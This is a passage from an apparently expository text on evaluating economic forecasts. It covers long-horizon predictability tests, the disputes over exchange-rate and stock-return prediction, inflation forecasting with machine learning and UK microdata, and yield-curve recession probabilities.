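β₁(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᴶ⁻¹)

With ρ = 0.953, the five-year slope is 4.55 times the one-year slope. R² is proportional to the squared slope divided by the variance of the return. That variance grows in proportion to the horizon, so the five-year R² is 4.55²/5 ≈ 4.1 times the one-year R².

To check this in small samples, Boudoukh and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of 75 years of data with no predictability. The table, from the 2005 working version, compares the simulated growth in R² with the growth in actual US data for 1926 to 2004. The simulated ratios exclude runs with a one-year R² of 0.5 percent or less.

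| Return horizon | R² relative to 1 year, formula | Simulated, no predictability | Actual data, dividend yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 4 years | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 years | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

In the actual data, R² rose from 5 percent at a one-year horizon to 21 percent at five years. In the simulations, R² increased at every step in 52 percent of runs, and the slopes rose or fell steadily in 66 percent. If the five slopes had been independent, less than 1 percent of runs would have shown a steady pattern.

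Returns could still be predictable. If the dividend yield predicts next year's return and follows an AR(1), the true slopes grow by the same formula. A real gain can also rise with the horizon, as with the slow indicator described earlier. The rise in R² is therefore consistent with both predictable and unpredictable returns. The one-year result was not considered impressive, and the five-year result adds almost no evidence beyond it.

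Boudoukh and colleagues then tested all five horizons together, allowing for the correlation between them. Using simulated critical values, they found that none of the standard predictors, including the dividend yield, was significant at the 10 percent level. Two newer variables were significant: the payout yield after subtracting new share issues, and the share of equity in all new securities that companies issue. For persistent variables, R² tends to rise steadily with the horizon by chance alone. The R² of these two variables did not, which counts as evidence of predictability.

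### Testing a difference in accuracy

An out-of-sample test avoids the inflated fit, but a lower MSE could still be due to luck. The standard way to check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which subtracts the second model's squared error from the first's at each date. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, which has to allow for the correlation between overlapping forecasts. In large samples, a value above 1.645 supports the second model at the 5 percent level.

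McCracken and Sapp (2004) explain in *Evaluating the Predictability of Exchange Rates using Long Horizon Regressions* that comparing the test statistic for a difference in MSE with a normal cutoff is valid when neither model contains the other, but not when one does. An autoregression is the same as an autoregression plus an indicator with β set to zero, so the larger model contains the smaller. If β really is zero, the two forecasts differ only through estimation error. The larger model then has the higher expected MSE, by about σ²/T for each extra coefficient, and the statistic tends to be below zero instead of around it. A forecaster who uses the normal cutoff will too often miss an indicator with real predictive content.

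Clark and West developed a correction, which they describe for tests against a no-change forecast in *Using out-of-sample mean squared prediction errors to test the Martingale difference hypothesis*. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the small and large models, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ their forecasts. If the indicator is useless, the expected value of e₂² exceeds that of e₁² by the average of (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)², which is the noise added by estimating the extra coefficients. Subtracting this noise gives the adjusted difference

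e₁² − [e₂² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²]

The forecaster averages the adjusted difference over the test dates and divides the average by its standard error, as before. The adjusted difference equals 2e₁(e₁ − e₂), so it measures whether the small model's errors tend to have the same sign as the large model's forecast minus the small model's.

For example, suppose the small model has an MSE of 1.00, the large one has 1.01, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 0.03. The adjusted difference is 1.00 − (1.01 − 0.03) = 0.02, which favours the indicator even though the large model was less accurate. A significant difference would show that the indicator contains information, but a forecaster who used the large model alone would still have done worse. A weighted average with one third on the large model and two thirds on the small one would have had an MSE of 0.997, only 0.3 percent lower than the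 small model's.

A Clark–West test can be significant even when adding an indicator does not lower the MSE, so studies that report only the test result can overstate the indicator's practical value.

### The exchange-rate dispute

Meese and Rogoff reported in 1983 that no economic model of exchange rates consistently forecast better than a random walk. Mark (1995), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, seemed to overturn this result at long horizons. He used a monetary model, in which the value of a currency depends on each country's money supply and income. For four dollar exchange rates from 1973 to 1991, he regressed the change over the next 1 to 16 quarters on the current gap between the actual rate and the rate the model implied. The slopes and R² rose with the horizon, and R² for the German mark was 0.76 at 16 quarters. At long horizons, the model's forecasts were also more accurate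 than the random walk's.

Those 76 quarters contain fewer than five separate 16-quarter changes. Berkowitz and Giorgianni (1996), in *Long-Horizon Exchange Rate Predictability?*, ran the same regressions on 1,000 simulated pairs of unrelated series. In each pair, one series behaved like the dollar–mark rate and the other like its monetary value.

| Horizon (quarters) | Median R², unrelated series | R² exceeded in 5% of runs |
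|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Unrelated series produce an R² nearly as high as Mark's 0.76 in one run out of twenty, and he examined four currencies, which gave him four chances to find a value that high. With 576 quarters (144 years) of data, the median R² for unrelated series at a 16-quarter horizon was only 0.07.

Mark allowed for small-sample problems by comparing his results with simulated data in which the exchange rate was unpredictable. But his simulations assumed that the gap between the actual and implied rates returns to a mean. Berkowitz and Giorgianni objected that if the two series are unrelated, the gap behaves like a random walk, so the simulations don't represent the case he wanted to rule out.

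They also used a regression that avoids overlapping outcomes by predicting the exchange rate's change over a single quarter from the sum of the last k gaps, instead of predicting the change over k quarters from one gap. None of the four currencies was predictable at the 10 percent level at any horizon. The German mark came close at 16 quarters, with a t-statistic of 2.51 against a simulated cutoff of 2.55. They contrast its R² of 0.13 with Mark's 0.76, but a large difference is not surprising, because the first is a share of the variance of one-quarter changes and the second is a share of the variance of 16-quarter changes.

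In *Does the Absence of Cointegration Explain the Typical Findings*, Berben and van Dijk (1998) repeated Mark's regressions with data extended to 1997. R² still rose with the horizon, but less convincingly, mainly because the US money supply fell after 1994 while the exchange rates and incomes did not change to match. They also showed that, in large samples, long-horizon tests are no better than one-quarter tests at detecting a real relation.

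In *Exchange Rates and Monetary Fundamentals*, Kilian (1999) used a new simulation method to reconcile these findings with Mark's. He found some evidence that exchange rates are predictable, but none that they are more predictable at longer horizons. This removes the most striking part of Mark's result, but it doesn't show that the monetary model is useless.

McCracken and Sapp evaluated structural exchange-rate models on data from 1973 to 1998, using tests designed for the case where one model contains the other. They found more predictability than the Diebold–Mariano approach had, at both short and long horizons. Their benchmark was a random walk with drift, which lets the exchange rate trend up or down. A structural model with a constant can also capture a trend, and against a random walk without drift, that could look like a gain from money and income data.

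They ran five tests on four models for four currencies at five horizons. About 40 of the 400 results would pass at the 10 percent level by chance, so they calculated q-values. If a researcher accepts every result with a q-value of 5 percent or less, about 5 percent of the accepted results should be false.

Later evidence has not settled the question. *Forecasting Exchange Rates of Major Currencies with Long Maturity Rates* (2020) quotes a 2013 survey in which Rossi judged the evidence unfavourable to traditional economic predictors, except possibly the monetary model at very long horizons. Engel and Wu (2025), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, report a much better fit since 1999. Their model of monthly changes uses real interest rates, inflation, the US trade balance, and measures of global risk and demand for safe dollar assets. It explains 25 to 30 percent of the variation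 for the euro, the pound and three other currencies, and 40 percent for the Canadian and Australian dollars. The same model fitted poorly in the decades before 2000, which they attribute to less credible monetary policy.

Engel and Wu also ran a rolling out-of-sample test, in which the Clark–West statistic strongly favours the model over a random walk in later periods. But the test is ex post, because the model explains each month's exchange rate with the same month's interest rates and risk measures. The result is good evidence that exchange rates are connected to the economy, but much weaker evidence that anyone can predict them.

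### The stock-return dispute

The dispute over stock returns centred on out-of-sample tests. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Goyal and Welch examined the variables that earlier papers had proposed for predicting the equity premium (the return on shares above that on safe assets), including the dividend yield, interest rates and the ratio of companies' book value to market value. Those papers had typically shown that their variables fitted past data, but Goyal and Welch found that none would have helped an investor out of sample.

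Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the original 17 predictors and 29 more from 26 later papers, using data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer predictors were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out of sample. A small number did reasonably well both in-sample and out of sample.

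An earlier version of Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, with data up to 2020, lists 54 results. Of these, 38 have a negative out-of-sample R² against the average of past returns. The table shows a few examples.

| Predictor | Data | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | Monthly | 0.1% | −0.1% |
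| A factor built from many stocks' valuations | Monthly | 3.8% | −2.2% |
| Consumption relative to wealth | Quarterly | 0.2% | −11.6% |
| Investment relative to capital | Quarterly | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Equity share of new issues | Annual | 3.7% | −15.7% |
| Company accruals | Annual | 12.8% | 16.7% |

The valuation factor had an in-sample t-statistic of 3.4, which would usually be convincing, but it forecast less accurately than the average. The equity share of new issues is one of the two variables that passed Boudoukh and colleagues' joint test, yet its out-of-sample R² was −0.3 percent in a second set of annual results. Passing a careful in-sample test therefore did not guarantee useful forecasts either.

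Accruals, the part of company earnings not yet received in cash, did best. But annual data leave only a few dozen outcomes to test, and with 46 variables, about two should pass at the 5 percent level by chance. The tests also include the years in which the original researchers discovered each variable, which favours the variables. However, a negative out-of-sample R² doesn't prove there is no relation. The relation may be too weak to estimate with the available data, as the σ²/T rule implies, or it may have changed over time.

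### Weak benchmarks

Weak benchmarks, like the one that made the river gauge look better than it was, arise most easily at long horizons. For an AR(1) series with φ = 0.8, the 12-month-ahead MSE of the no-change forecast is 1.86 times the variance of the series. A forecast of the long-run mean has an MSE 46 percent lower than that, even though its forecast skill is zero.

A software replication of a 2021 study by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues shows how such a benchmark can arise by accident. The study compared machine-learning methods with a factor model on ten monthly US series, at horizons of 1 to 24 months. macroforecast's *Replicating Goulet Coulombe et al. (2021)* documents the problem, which was in the replication software and did not affect the published study.

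For unemployment, the target at 24 months is the average monthly change over the next two years. The benchmark was supposed to predict it with a direct regression on recent monthly changes and common factors, but the software used past values of the two-year average instead. The latest complete average covers the two years before the forecast date. Neighbouring averages share 23 of their 24 months, so the model estimated a coefficient close to one and repeated the old average as its forecast.

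That forecast varied as much as the outcomes did but was almost uncorrelated with them. Its error variance was therefore about the sum of the two variances, or twice the target's variance. This made the typical error about √2 times the target's standard deviation and R²(24) about −1.

Correcting the lags revealed that the software was also dropping all the common factors, which turned the factor model into a plain autoregression. The table shows the benchmark's root mean squared error (RMSE) for 24-month-ahead unemployment forecasts after each correction, and how much a rival model with an RMSE of 0.0665 would seem to improve on it.

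| Benchmark | RMSE | Apparent cut in MSE by the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Stale lags | 0.1016 | 57% |
| Recent lags, factors missing | 0.0726 | 16% |
| Recent lags and factors | 0.0665 | 0% |

The published study gives 0.068 for this benchmark, close to the fully corrected figure. The autoregression, which used recent lags but no factors, had a typical error about equal to the target's standard deviation, so it had roughly no skill two years ahead. But it would have appeared to halve the MSE relative to the faulty benchmark.

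The fault was easy to miss because it had little effect at short horizons. Across all the series and models, the replication's error ratios differed from the published ones by about 0.03 on average at one month and 0.17 at 24 months. A researcher looking only at the ratios could have concluded that the other methods became more valuable as the horizon grew.

The choice of benchmark can change the result even when the software works as intended. For housing starts at 24 months, the replication first compared an autoregression with a factor model, both of which forecast each month separately and averaged the results. The autoregression's RMSE was 11 percent lower. The published study uses the direct factor model as the benchmark for both direct and month-by-month forecasts. Against that benchmark, the same autoregression's RMSE was 57 percent higher.

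## Do macroeconomic data improve inflation forecasts?

Inflation's own history is hard to improve on for forecasting, because inflation has one of the longest content horizons of any macroeconomic series. Economists have theories about what drives inflation, and governments publish monthly data on jobs, wages, output and commodity prices. But in US data from 1984 to 2004, adding measures of economic activity to inflation's history usually made forecasts a year or more ahead worse. Machine-learning methods that use many more series have since done better, though a detailed test on UK data found gains only after 2020.

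### Unemployment and the naive forecast

Unemployment is the indicator with the longest record. The Phillips curve, which the economist A.W. Phillips found in British data in 1958, links low unemployment to faster growth in wages, and so in prices. In the modern version, inflation holds steady at a certain unemployment rate and rises when unemployment falls below it. Clement (2001), in *The Magic's Gone*, reports that from 1960 to 1983 the steady rate in the US was about 6 percent, and unemployment of 4 percent pointed to a rise of about one percentage point in inflation over the next year. From 1984 to 1999, the same unemployment rate pointed to a rise of only a quarter of a point.

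In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) compared Phillips-curve forecasts with a naive forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the last year. Over the 15 years they tested, none of the Phillips-curve forecasts was more accurate than the naive one, and they predicted changes in inflation no better than a coin flip. According to Clement's account of the paper, the naive forecast was 88 percent more accurate than a textbook Phillips curve. It was as accurate as, or slightly more accurate than, two more elaborate models, one of which used an index of 85 activity indicators. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts for 1984 to 1996 had almost the same error as the naive forecast.

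That test covered one horizon and one period. Stock and Watson (2007) compared several horizons before and after 1984 in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* They forecast average inflation in the GDP price index over the next h quarters. The table gives each forecast's MSE relative to an autoregression, so a value below 1 means the forecast was more accurate than one using only past inflation.

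| Forecast | Test period | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1970–1983 | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 1984–2004 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| AR plus unemployment | 1970–1983 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| AR plus unemployment | 1984–2004 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.48 | 1.78 |
| AR plus factory capacity use | 1970–1983 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
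| AR plus factory capacity use | 1984–2004 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.52 |

Unemployment helped most at the longest horizon in the first period, as expected of a slow indicator, but did the most harm there in the second. The eight-quarter figures are imprecise because 14 years contain only seven separate two-year spans. At four quarters, Stock and Watson put the standard errors of such ratios at 0.05 to 0.20, and the change from 0.88 to 1.48 is well beyond that. Even after 1984, the naive forecast was less accurate than the autoregression at one and two quarters, so its success is narrower than its reputation suggests.

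Over the same years, inflation became much easier to forecast in absolute terms. The autoregression's typical error a year ahead fell from 1.89 percentage points to 0.62. But it also became harder to improve on a simple forecast.

### Why last year's inflation was such a good guide

Stock and Watson explain both changes with a small model of inflation π:

πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The trend τ is a random walk, and η is noise that lasts one quarter. The best forecast at every horizon is today's estimate of the trend, which is a weighted average of past inflation. Inflation j quarters ago gets the weight (1 − θ)·θʲ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the trend varies less relative to the noise.

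Between 1960–1983 and 1984–2004, the standard deviation of the trend shocks fell from 0.91 to 0.26 points, while that of the noise changed little, from 0.66 to 0.61. The estimate of θ rose from about 0.28 to 0.66. With θ at 0.25, the latest quarter gets a weight of 0.75, and an average of the last four quarters is a poor substitute for the best forecast. With θ at 0.65, the last four quarters get weights of 0.35, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10, so Atkeson and Ohanian's naive forecast, which gives each of them 0.25, came close to the best one in the years they tested it on.

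The model may also explain why activity indicators stopped helping. Future trend shocks made up 1.57 of its four-quarter MSE of 1.99 in the first period, but only 0.13 of 0.35 in the second. Activity measures are useful mostly for predicting changes in the trend, and the trend changed little after 1984. Stock and Watson add that the activity measures became less variable and that the coefficients linking them to inflation changed, although the evidence on the coefficients' stability is mixed. They thought it imprudent to settle on any model with fixed parameters, because the behaviour of inflation had changed before and could change again.

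### Many series at once

The Phillips curve uses one or two indicators. Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, gave machine-learning methods many series and found them systematically more accurate than the standard benchmarks for US inflation. The most accurate was the random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree uses a random sample of the data and random subsets of the predictors to sort past months into similar groups, then forecasts the average outcome in the group that matches the current month. Averaging many trees reduces the estimation error that makes ordinary regressions with dozens of predictors forecast badly. Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, replicated the main results.

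### The same contest with real-time data

These studies usually use revised data instead of the data available at the time, known as vintage or real-time data. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, tested whether that matters. They reconstructed the data available each month from ALFRED, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archive that keeps every published version of each series. They then forecast year-on-year US consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, once with these data and once with revised data, refitting every model monthly. The nine predictors were current inflation and its two previous values, unemployment and its gap from a five-year average, growth in payrolls and GDP, a second inflation measure, and the gap between long and short interest rates.

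The table gives the MSE of six of the eight models on real-time data, relative to the no-change forecast. Gradient boosting also uses decision trees, but it fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AR(1) | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| Phillips curve | 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Linear regression on all nine predictors | 1.44 | 1.80 | 1.03 |
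| Random forest | 1.28 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

No method beat the no-change forecast at three months. At 6 and 12 months, gradient boosting had less than half the Phillips curve's MSE, but no other machine-learning method had a comparable lead at both horizons. Even this lead is statistically weak, with a p-value of 0.097 at six months and 0.22 at twelve, where overlapping forecasts leave fewer than 20 separate years. Agyekum and Obese ran 12 comparisons between machine learning and the Phillips curve, and one was significant at the 10 percent level, about what chance would produce.

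The gradient-boosting result is also odd because its typical error rose by only 4 percent between the three-month and six-month horizons, while the random forest's rose by 39 percent with the same predictors and the no-change forecast's rose by 60 percent. Researchers should replicate this result before relying on it.

Switching from revised to real-time data changed accuracy very little for most models. The exception was the linear regression on all nine predictors, whose typical error at 12 months rose from 1.78 to 2.17 points, though this difference was not significant. Gradient boosting did slightly better with real-time data at the two longer horizons.

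The random forest did rely on different predictors with real-time data than with revised data. Agyekum and Obese measured this at the three-month horizon with SHAP values, which split each forecast into a contribution from each predictor. With real-time data, current consumer price inflation contributed 0.83 points on average, its two earlier values only about 0.03 each, and inflation in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE) 0.04. With revised data, PCE inflation contributed 0.78 and current consumer price inflation only 0.22. They conclude that the importance of PCE inflation is largely an artefact of using revised data, which forecasters did not have at the time.

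The forest may have ignored real-time PCE inflation for two simpler reasons. The two inflation measures usually move together, so a forest can use either one and forecast about equally well. The real-time PCE series also looks faulty. Agyekum and Obese report a gap of up to 11.1 percentage points between the first and final figures for year-on-year PCE inflation, which is more than the whole range of PCE inflation in those years. The likely cause is rebasing, in which statisticians rescale the index every few years so that a more recent year equals 100. Dividing a first-published value on the new scale by a first-published value on the old one gives a false inflation rate. Rebasing lowers the price index and raises real GDP, and the average gaps for the two series have the signs this would produce. If rebasing is the cause, the forest ignored the series because of an error that a forecaster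 at the time would have avoided by taking both values from the same release.

### UK inflation before and after 2020

The US studies mostly report averages over long periods. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) splits its results for UK inflation at 2020 and covers every horizon from 1 to 24 months. It forecasts the one-month percentage change in the consumer price index, without seasonal adjustment. Standard seasonal adjustment uses later months to smooth earlier ones, which gives a model a little information from the future. Medeiros and colleagues used adjusted data, so their tests have some of this bias.

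The history-only benchmark is a seasonal ARIMA model, which forecasts inflation from its recent values, its values a year earlier and its past forecast errors. It can also model changes in inflation, as a random walk does. Each month Chen and colleagues refitted many versions on the latest ten years of data and used the one with the smallest errors over the last four years. These included Atkeson and Ohanian's average and the model Stock and Watson favoured, so this benchmark is much stronger than a plain AR(1).

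The competing forecasts come from gradient-boosted trees, with a separate model for each horizon and the same ten-year window. One set used a year of lags of 36 monthly series, including wages, rents, exchange rates, energy and food prices, house prices and interest rates. Chen and colleagues kept only series that are rarely revised or for which they could use early releases. The other set used the individual prices that make up the index.

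The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the forecast errors regardless of sign, in percentage points of monthly inflation. For scale, inflation of 2 percent a year is about 0.17 percent a month.

| Horizon (months) | History only, 2015–19 | Macro data, 2015–19 | Individual prices, 2015–19 | History only, 2020–24 | Macro data, 2020–24 | Individual prices, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
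| 1 | 0.136 | 0.171 | 0.185 | 0.392 | 0.361 | 0.358 |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.427 | 0.422 | 0.340 |
| 12 | 0.156 | 0.188 | 0.176 | 0.424 | 0.466 | 0.416 |
| 20 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.212 | 0.471 | 0.417 | 0.427 |
| 21 | 0.166 | 0.199 | 0.219 | 0.653 | 0.434 | 0.422 |
| 24 | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.227 | 0.581 | 0.411 | 0.427 |

Before 2020, the macroeconomic forecast was less accurate than the forecast based on past inflation at all 24 horizons. The gap averaged about 16 percent and was smallest at 13 months, at 5.2 percent. After 2020, the macroeconomic forecast was more accurate at every horizon except two to five months and twelve months. The average gain was 10.5 percent, and the largest gains, 29 to 42 percent, came at 21 to 24 months.

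Those large gains came more from the benchmark's errors than from the predictive value of the macroeconomic data. Neither model predicted the surge of 2021 and 2022, and at 12 months the macroeconomic forecast stayed flat throughout. The difference came in 2023 and 2024, when inflation fell but the history-only model's long-range forecasts, made during the surge, had predicted that it would stay high. The history-only model's error rose by 39 percent between horizons of 20 and 21 months, while the macroeconomic forecast's rose by 4 percent. A jump that sharp suggests a few very bad forecasts, or a switch to a different version of the model, more than a gradual loss of skill.

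The trees may have avoided the overshoot because their forecasts are averages of past outcomes, not because they used macroeconomic data. Such forecasts can't fall far outside the range of inflation in the training window, which in 2021 and 2022 consisted mostly of low-inflation years. This pulled two-year forecasts back towards low inflation. The trees trained on individual prices had almost the same errors at 21 to 24 months, despite very different inputs. Forecasting the ten-year average would also have avoided the overshoot. Testing boosted trees on past inflation alone would show how much of the gain comes from the macroeconomic series.

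The later window is also short. It runs from January 2020 to November 2024, and its 59 months contain only two full 24-month spans. Each forecast targets a single month, so the outcomes don't overlap, but forecasts made a month apart are affected by nearly the same two years of shocks. The 42 percent gain at 23 months therefore reflects a single inflation surge and its end.

### What individual prices add

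The UK statistics office collects about 90,000 price quotes a month, and roughly nine in ten are unchanged from the month before. Products enter and leave the data, so Chen and colleagues couldn't use each product's price as a predictor in their tree models. Instead, for each of 11 spending categories, they calculated the share of prices that hadn't changed, the average size of the changes, and the nine deciles of those changes. With 12 monthly lags, this gives 1,452 predictors.

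Before 2020, tree models that used macroeconomic data did worse than forecasts based only on past inflation at every horizon, by about 25 percent on average. After 2020 they did better at 23 of 24 horizons, by about 13 percent on average.

Some theories of pricing predict this pattern. If changing a price is costly, a firm waits until the gap between its price and the one it wants is large enough. After small shocks, the spread of these gaps across firms barely affects total inflation, so macroeconomic data contain everything useful. After a large shock, many firms change their prices at once, and how many do so depends on how close each one was to changing. Individual prices can also show shocks to particular firms or products that macroeconomic series miss.

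The detailed results only partly support this theory. Chen and colleagues measured how much each group of price statistics reduced the error of a forecast that already combined history and macroeconomic data. After 2020, the average and middle of the price changes reduced the error by 0.7 percent, the largest changes by 0.8 percent and the smallest by 0.5 percent. The share of unchanged prices contributed nothing, although it should contribute the most under a theory about how many firms adjust their prices. The calendar month, which the trees used in combination with the price data, contributed the most, at 1.0 percent.

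### Gains that come and go

The US results in the table above also show gains in turbulent years, as in the UK. Activity measures improved forecasts in 1970–1983, when inflation swung widely, and worsened them in the calm decades after. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, a survey of research since 1993, Stock and Watson (2008) found that such forecasts were better than a good history-only forecast in some periods and worse in others. For Brazil, Boaretto and Medeiros (2023) found that large datasets and machine learning helped mainly in volatile periods. From the start of the pandemic, a random forest using both total inflation and its components did especially well at intermediate and longer horizons.

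The Diebold–Mariano test averages over the whole sample, so it can miss gains like these. Picking out the good years afterwards and testing only those would find gains even where there are none. Chen and colleagues' scan test searches for good periods and corrects for having searched.

1. For every month and horizon, subtract the challenger's absolute error from the benchmark's. A positive difference means the challenger was closer.
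2. Take every run of 6 to 12 consecutive months and add up the differences within it, separately for each horizon. Call the total S.
3. Divide S by L^0.4 · Q^0.1, where L is the number of months in the run and Q is the sum of squared deviations of the differences from their average in that run. This makes runs of different lengths comparable. Dividing by the full standard deviation would make short runs with little variation look too impressive.
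4. Keep the largest result. With 215 months there are 1,449 runs and 24 horizons, so this is the best of 34,776 numbers.
5. Find out how large the best number would be by luck. Within each run, subtract the average difference, multiply each month's remainder by a random number with mean zero, and repeat steps 2 to 4. Chen and colleagues did this 4,999 times. The p-value is, in effect, the share of these simulated results that exceed the real one.

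If the differences are correlated from month to month, the random numbers are too. A second version of the test uses the whole sample as a single run to check for a lasting advantage.

The macroeconomic forecast had both an occasional advantage (p = 0.037) and a lasting one (p = 0.024) over the forecast from lagged history. The forecast from individual prices had an occasional advantage over the lagged-history forecast (p = 0.041) but no significant lasting one (p = 0.152). It had a lasting advantage over the macroeconomic forecast (p = 0.026) but no significant occasional one (p = 0.258).

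Chen and colleagues add a new forecast to their final combination if it passes either version of the test against every forecast already included. Using two tests at the 5 percent level can raise the false-positive rate for each comparison to nearly 10 percent, and none of the passing p-values is far below 0.05. They also use data up to November 2024 to choose which forecasts to combine from 2007 onwards. A forecaster in 2019 didn't have data from the years in which the new forecasts did best, and might have left both out.

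### Shifting weight between forecasts

A forecaster who expects an indicator to help only some of the time needs a rule for when to use it. Chen and colleagues use Fixed Share, which runs several forecasts and gives more weight to those that have recently been more accurate. They apply it to the history-only, macroeconomic and individual-price forecasts, separately at each horizon.

The three start with equal weights. When a new inflation figure arrives, the rule scores the forecasts of that month made h months earlier. It first shrinks each weight v slightly towards one third, so that no forecast drops out for good, and then penalises each forecast for its error:

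v ← (0.98·v + 0.02/3) · exp(−0.5 · absolute error)

It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the history-only forecast has a weight of 0.6 and misses by 0.8 points, while the other two forecasts have weights of 0.2 each and miss by 0.3 points. The history-only weight falls to 0.53 after one such month and to 0.24 after six such months. In calm years, when errors differ by perhaps 0.03 points, one month changes the relative weights by only about 1.5 percent.

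The rule has one more step, because the weights will apply to a month that is still h months away. It applies the 2 percent shrinkage h times without any new scores:

w = 0.98ʰ·v + (1 − 0.98ʰ)/3

This hardly matters at one month, but at 24 months it keeps only 62 percent of the learned weighting and replaces the rest with equal weights.

Before 2020, the forecast combining history, macroeconomic data and individual prices was about as accurate as history alone, with an MAE 1.2 percent higher on average and never more than 9 percent higher. After 2020 it was more accurate at all 24 horizons, by 16 percent on average and about 30 percent at the longest. Most of this gain came from combining history with macroeconomic data, since a version without individual prices was 13 percent more accurate than history alone. Adding the prices lowered the error by a further 2.9 percent. Chen and colleagues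 find that improvement highly significant (p = 0.001), but their test assumes that the months are independent. They first checked for correlation between months and found none, though the check has little power with only 59 months.

A single set of boosted trees trained on past inflation, macroeconomic series and price statistics together did worse than the combination, by about 20 percentage points before 2020 and 4 points after. With only 120 months of training data, the extra predictors added more estimation error than information. The single model was ahead only in the post-2020 period at horizons of 21 to 24 months, where every tree-based forecast did well.

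Fixed Share adapts best at short horizons, where forecast errors are known sooner. At six months, the average weight on individual prices rose from 0.21 before 2020 to 0.41 after. At 24 months, the error of a forecast made in January 2022 is not known until January 2024, after the surge had ended. In the version with two forecasts, the macroeconomic forecast had an average weight of 0.56 at 24 months before 2020 and 0.53 after, even though it was far more accurate in the later years. The rule had no time to shift weight to the better forecast, so the combination's 23 percent gain over history at that horizon came from averaging the two in nearly equal parts.

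## How far ahead does the yield curve predict growth and recessions?

The history of GDP growth helps forecast it for only a quarter or so, so an outside indicator could help further ahead. The most studied is the term spread, the interest rate on long-term government debt minus the rate on short-term debt. For the United States, it is usually the 10-year Treasury bond yield minus the 3-month Treasury bill yield. The yield curve, which shows how yield varies with maturity, normally slopes upwards and is "inverted" when short-term rates are higher than long-term ones. The Federal Reserve (2018) noted that this spread narrowed before each of the six most recent US recessions and that the curve inverted before five of them.

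### Why the spread might lead the economy

One explanation is monetary policy. When the Federal Reserve raises short-term rates to slow the economy, long-term rates usually rise by less, so the spread narrows. Higher borrowing costs reduce spending over the following quarters.

The other explanation is that the spread reflects investors' expectations. A 10-year yield is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the next ten years, plus a premium for holding long-term debt. Investors who expect a downturn also expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates, which lowers the 10-year yield today. Estrella and Mishkin (1998), in *Predicting U.S. Recessions*, cite earlier studies in which the spread kept its predictive power after controlling for monetary policy, so policy probably doesn't fully explain that power.

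### From a spread to a probability

A recession either happens or it doesn't, so forecasters use a probit model instead of an ordinary regression. The model assumes that a recession occurs when α + β·S plus a normally distributed shock is above zero, where S is the spread. The probability of a recession in a given month, seen from twelve months earlier, is then

P = Φ(α + β·Sₜ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The forecaster chooses the α and β that make the actual sequence of recessions and expansions most likely.

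Using monthly data from 1959 to 2009, the New York Fed (2025) estimates α = −0.5333 and β = −0.6330. The spread averaged 0.7822 percentage points in July 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread*. With these values, α + β × spread is −0.5333 − 0.6330 × 0.7822 = −1.028, so the estimated probability of a recession in July 2027 is Φ(−1.028), or 15.2 percent.

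The same coefficients give a recession probability of 4 percent for a spread of 2 points, 30 percent for a spread of zero and 54 percent for a spread of −1. The probability doesn't jump at zero, and it passes one half only when the spread falls below −0.84. When Estrella and Mishkin replaced the spread with a variable for inversions alone, it predicted recessions less well.

### One quarter ahead and one year ahead

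Estrella and Mishkin compared the spread with 26 other indicators at horizons of one to eight quarters. They fitted each probit model on quarterly data from 1959 up to the forecast date and forecast recessions from 1971 to early 1995. To allow for publication delays, they used only figures that would have been published by the end of each quarter, but they used later revisions of those figures.

Their score is a pseudo-R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a model that always gives the same probability. Like R²(h), it can be negative out of sample, but its values are not interchangeable with those of R²(h).

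| Indicator | 1 quarter | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term spread | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Stock prices (NYSE index) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Stock and Watson's 1989 leading index | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
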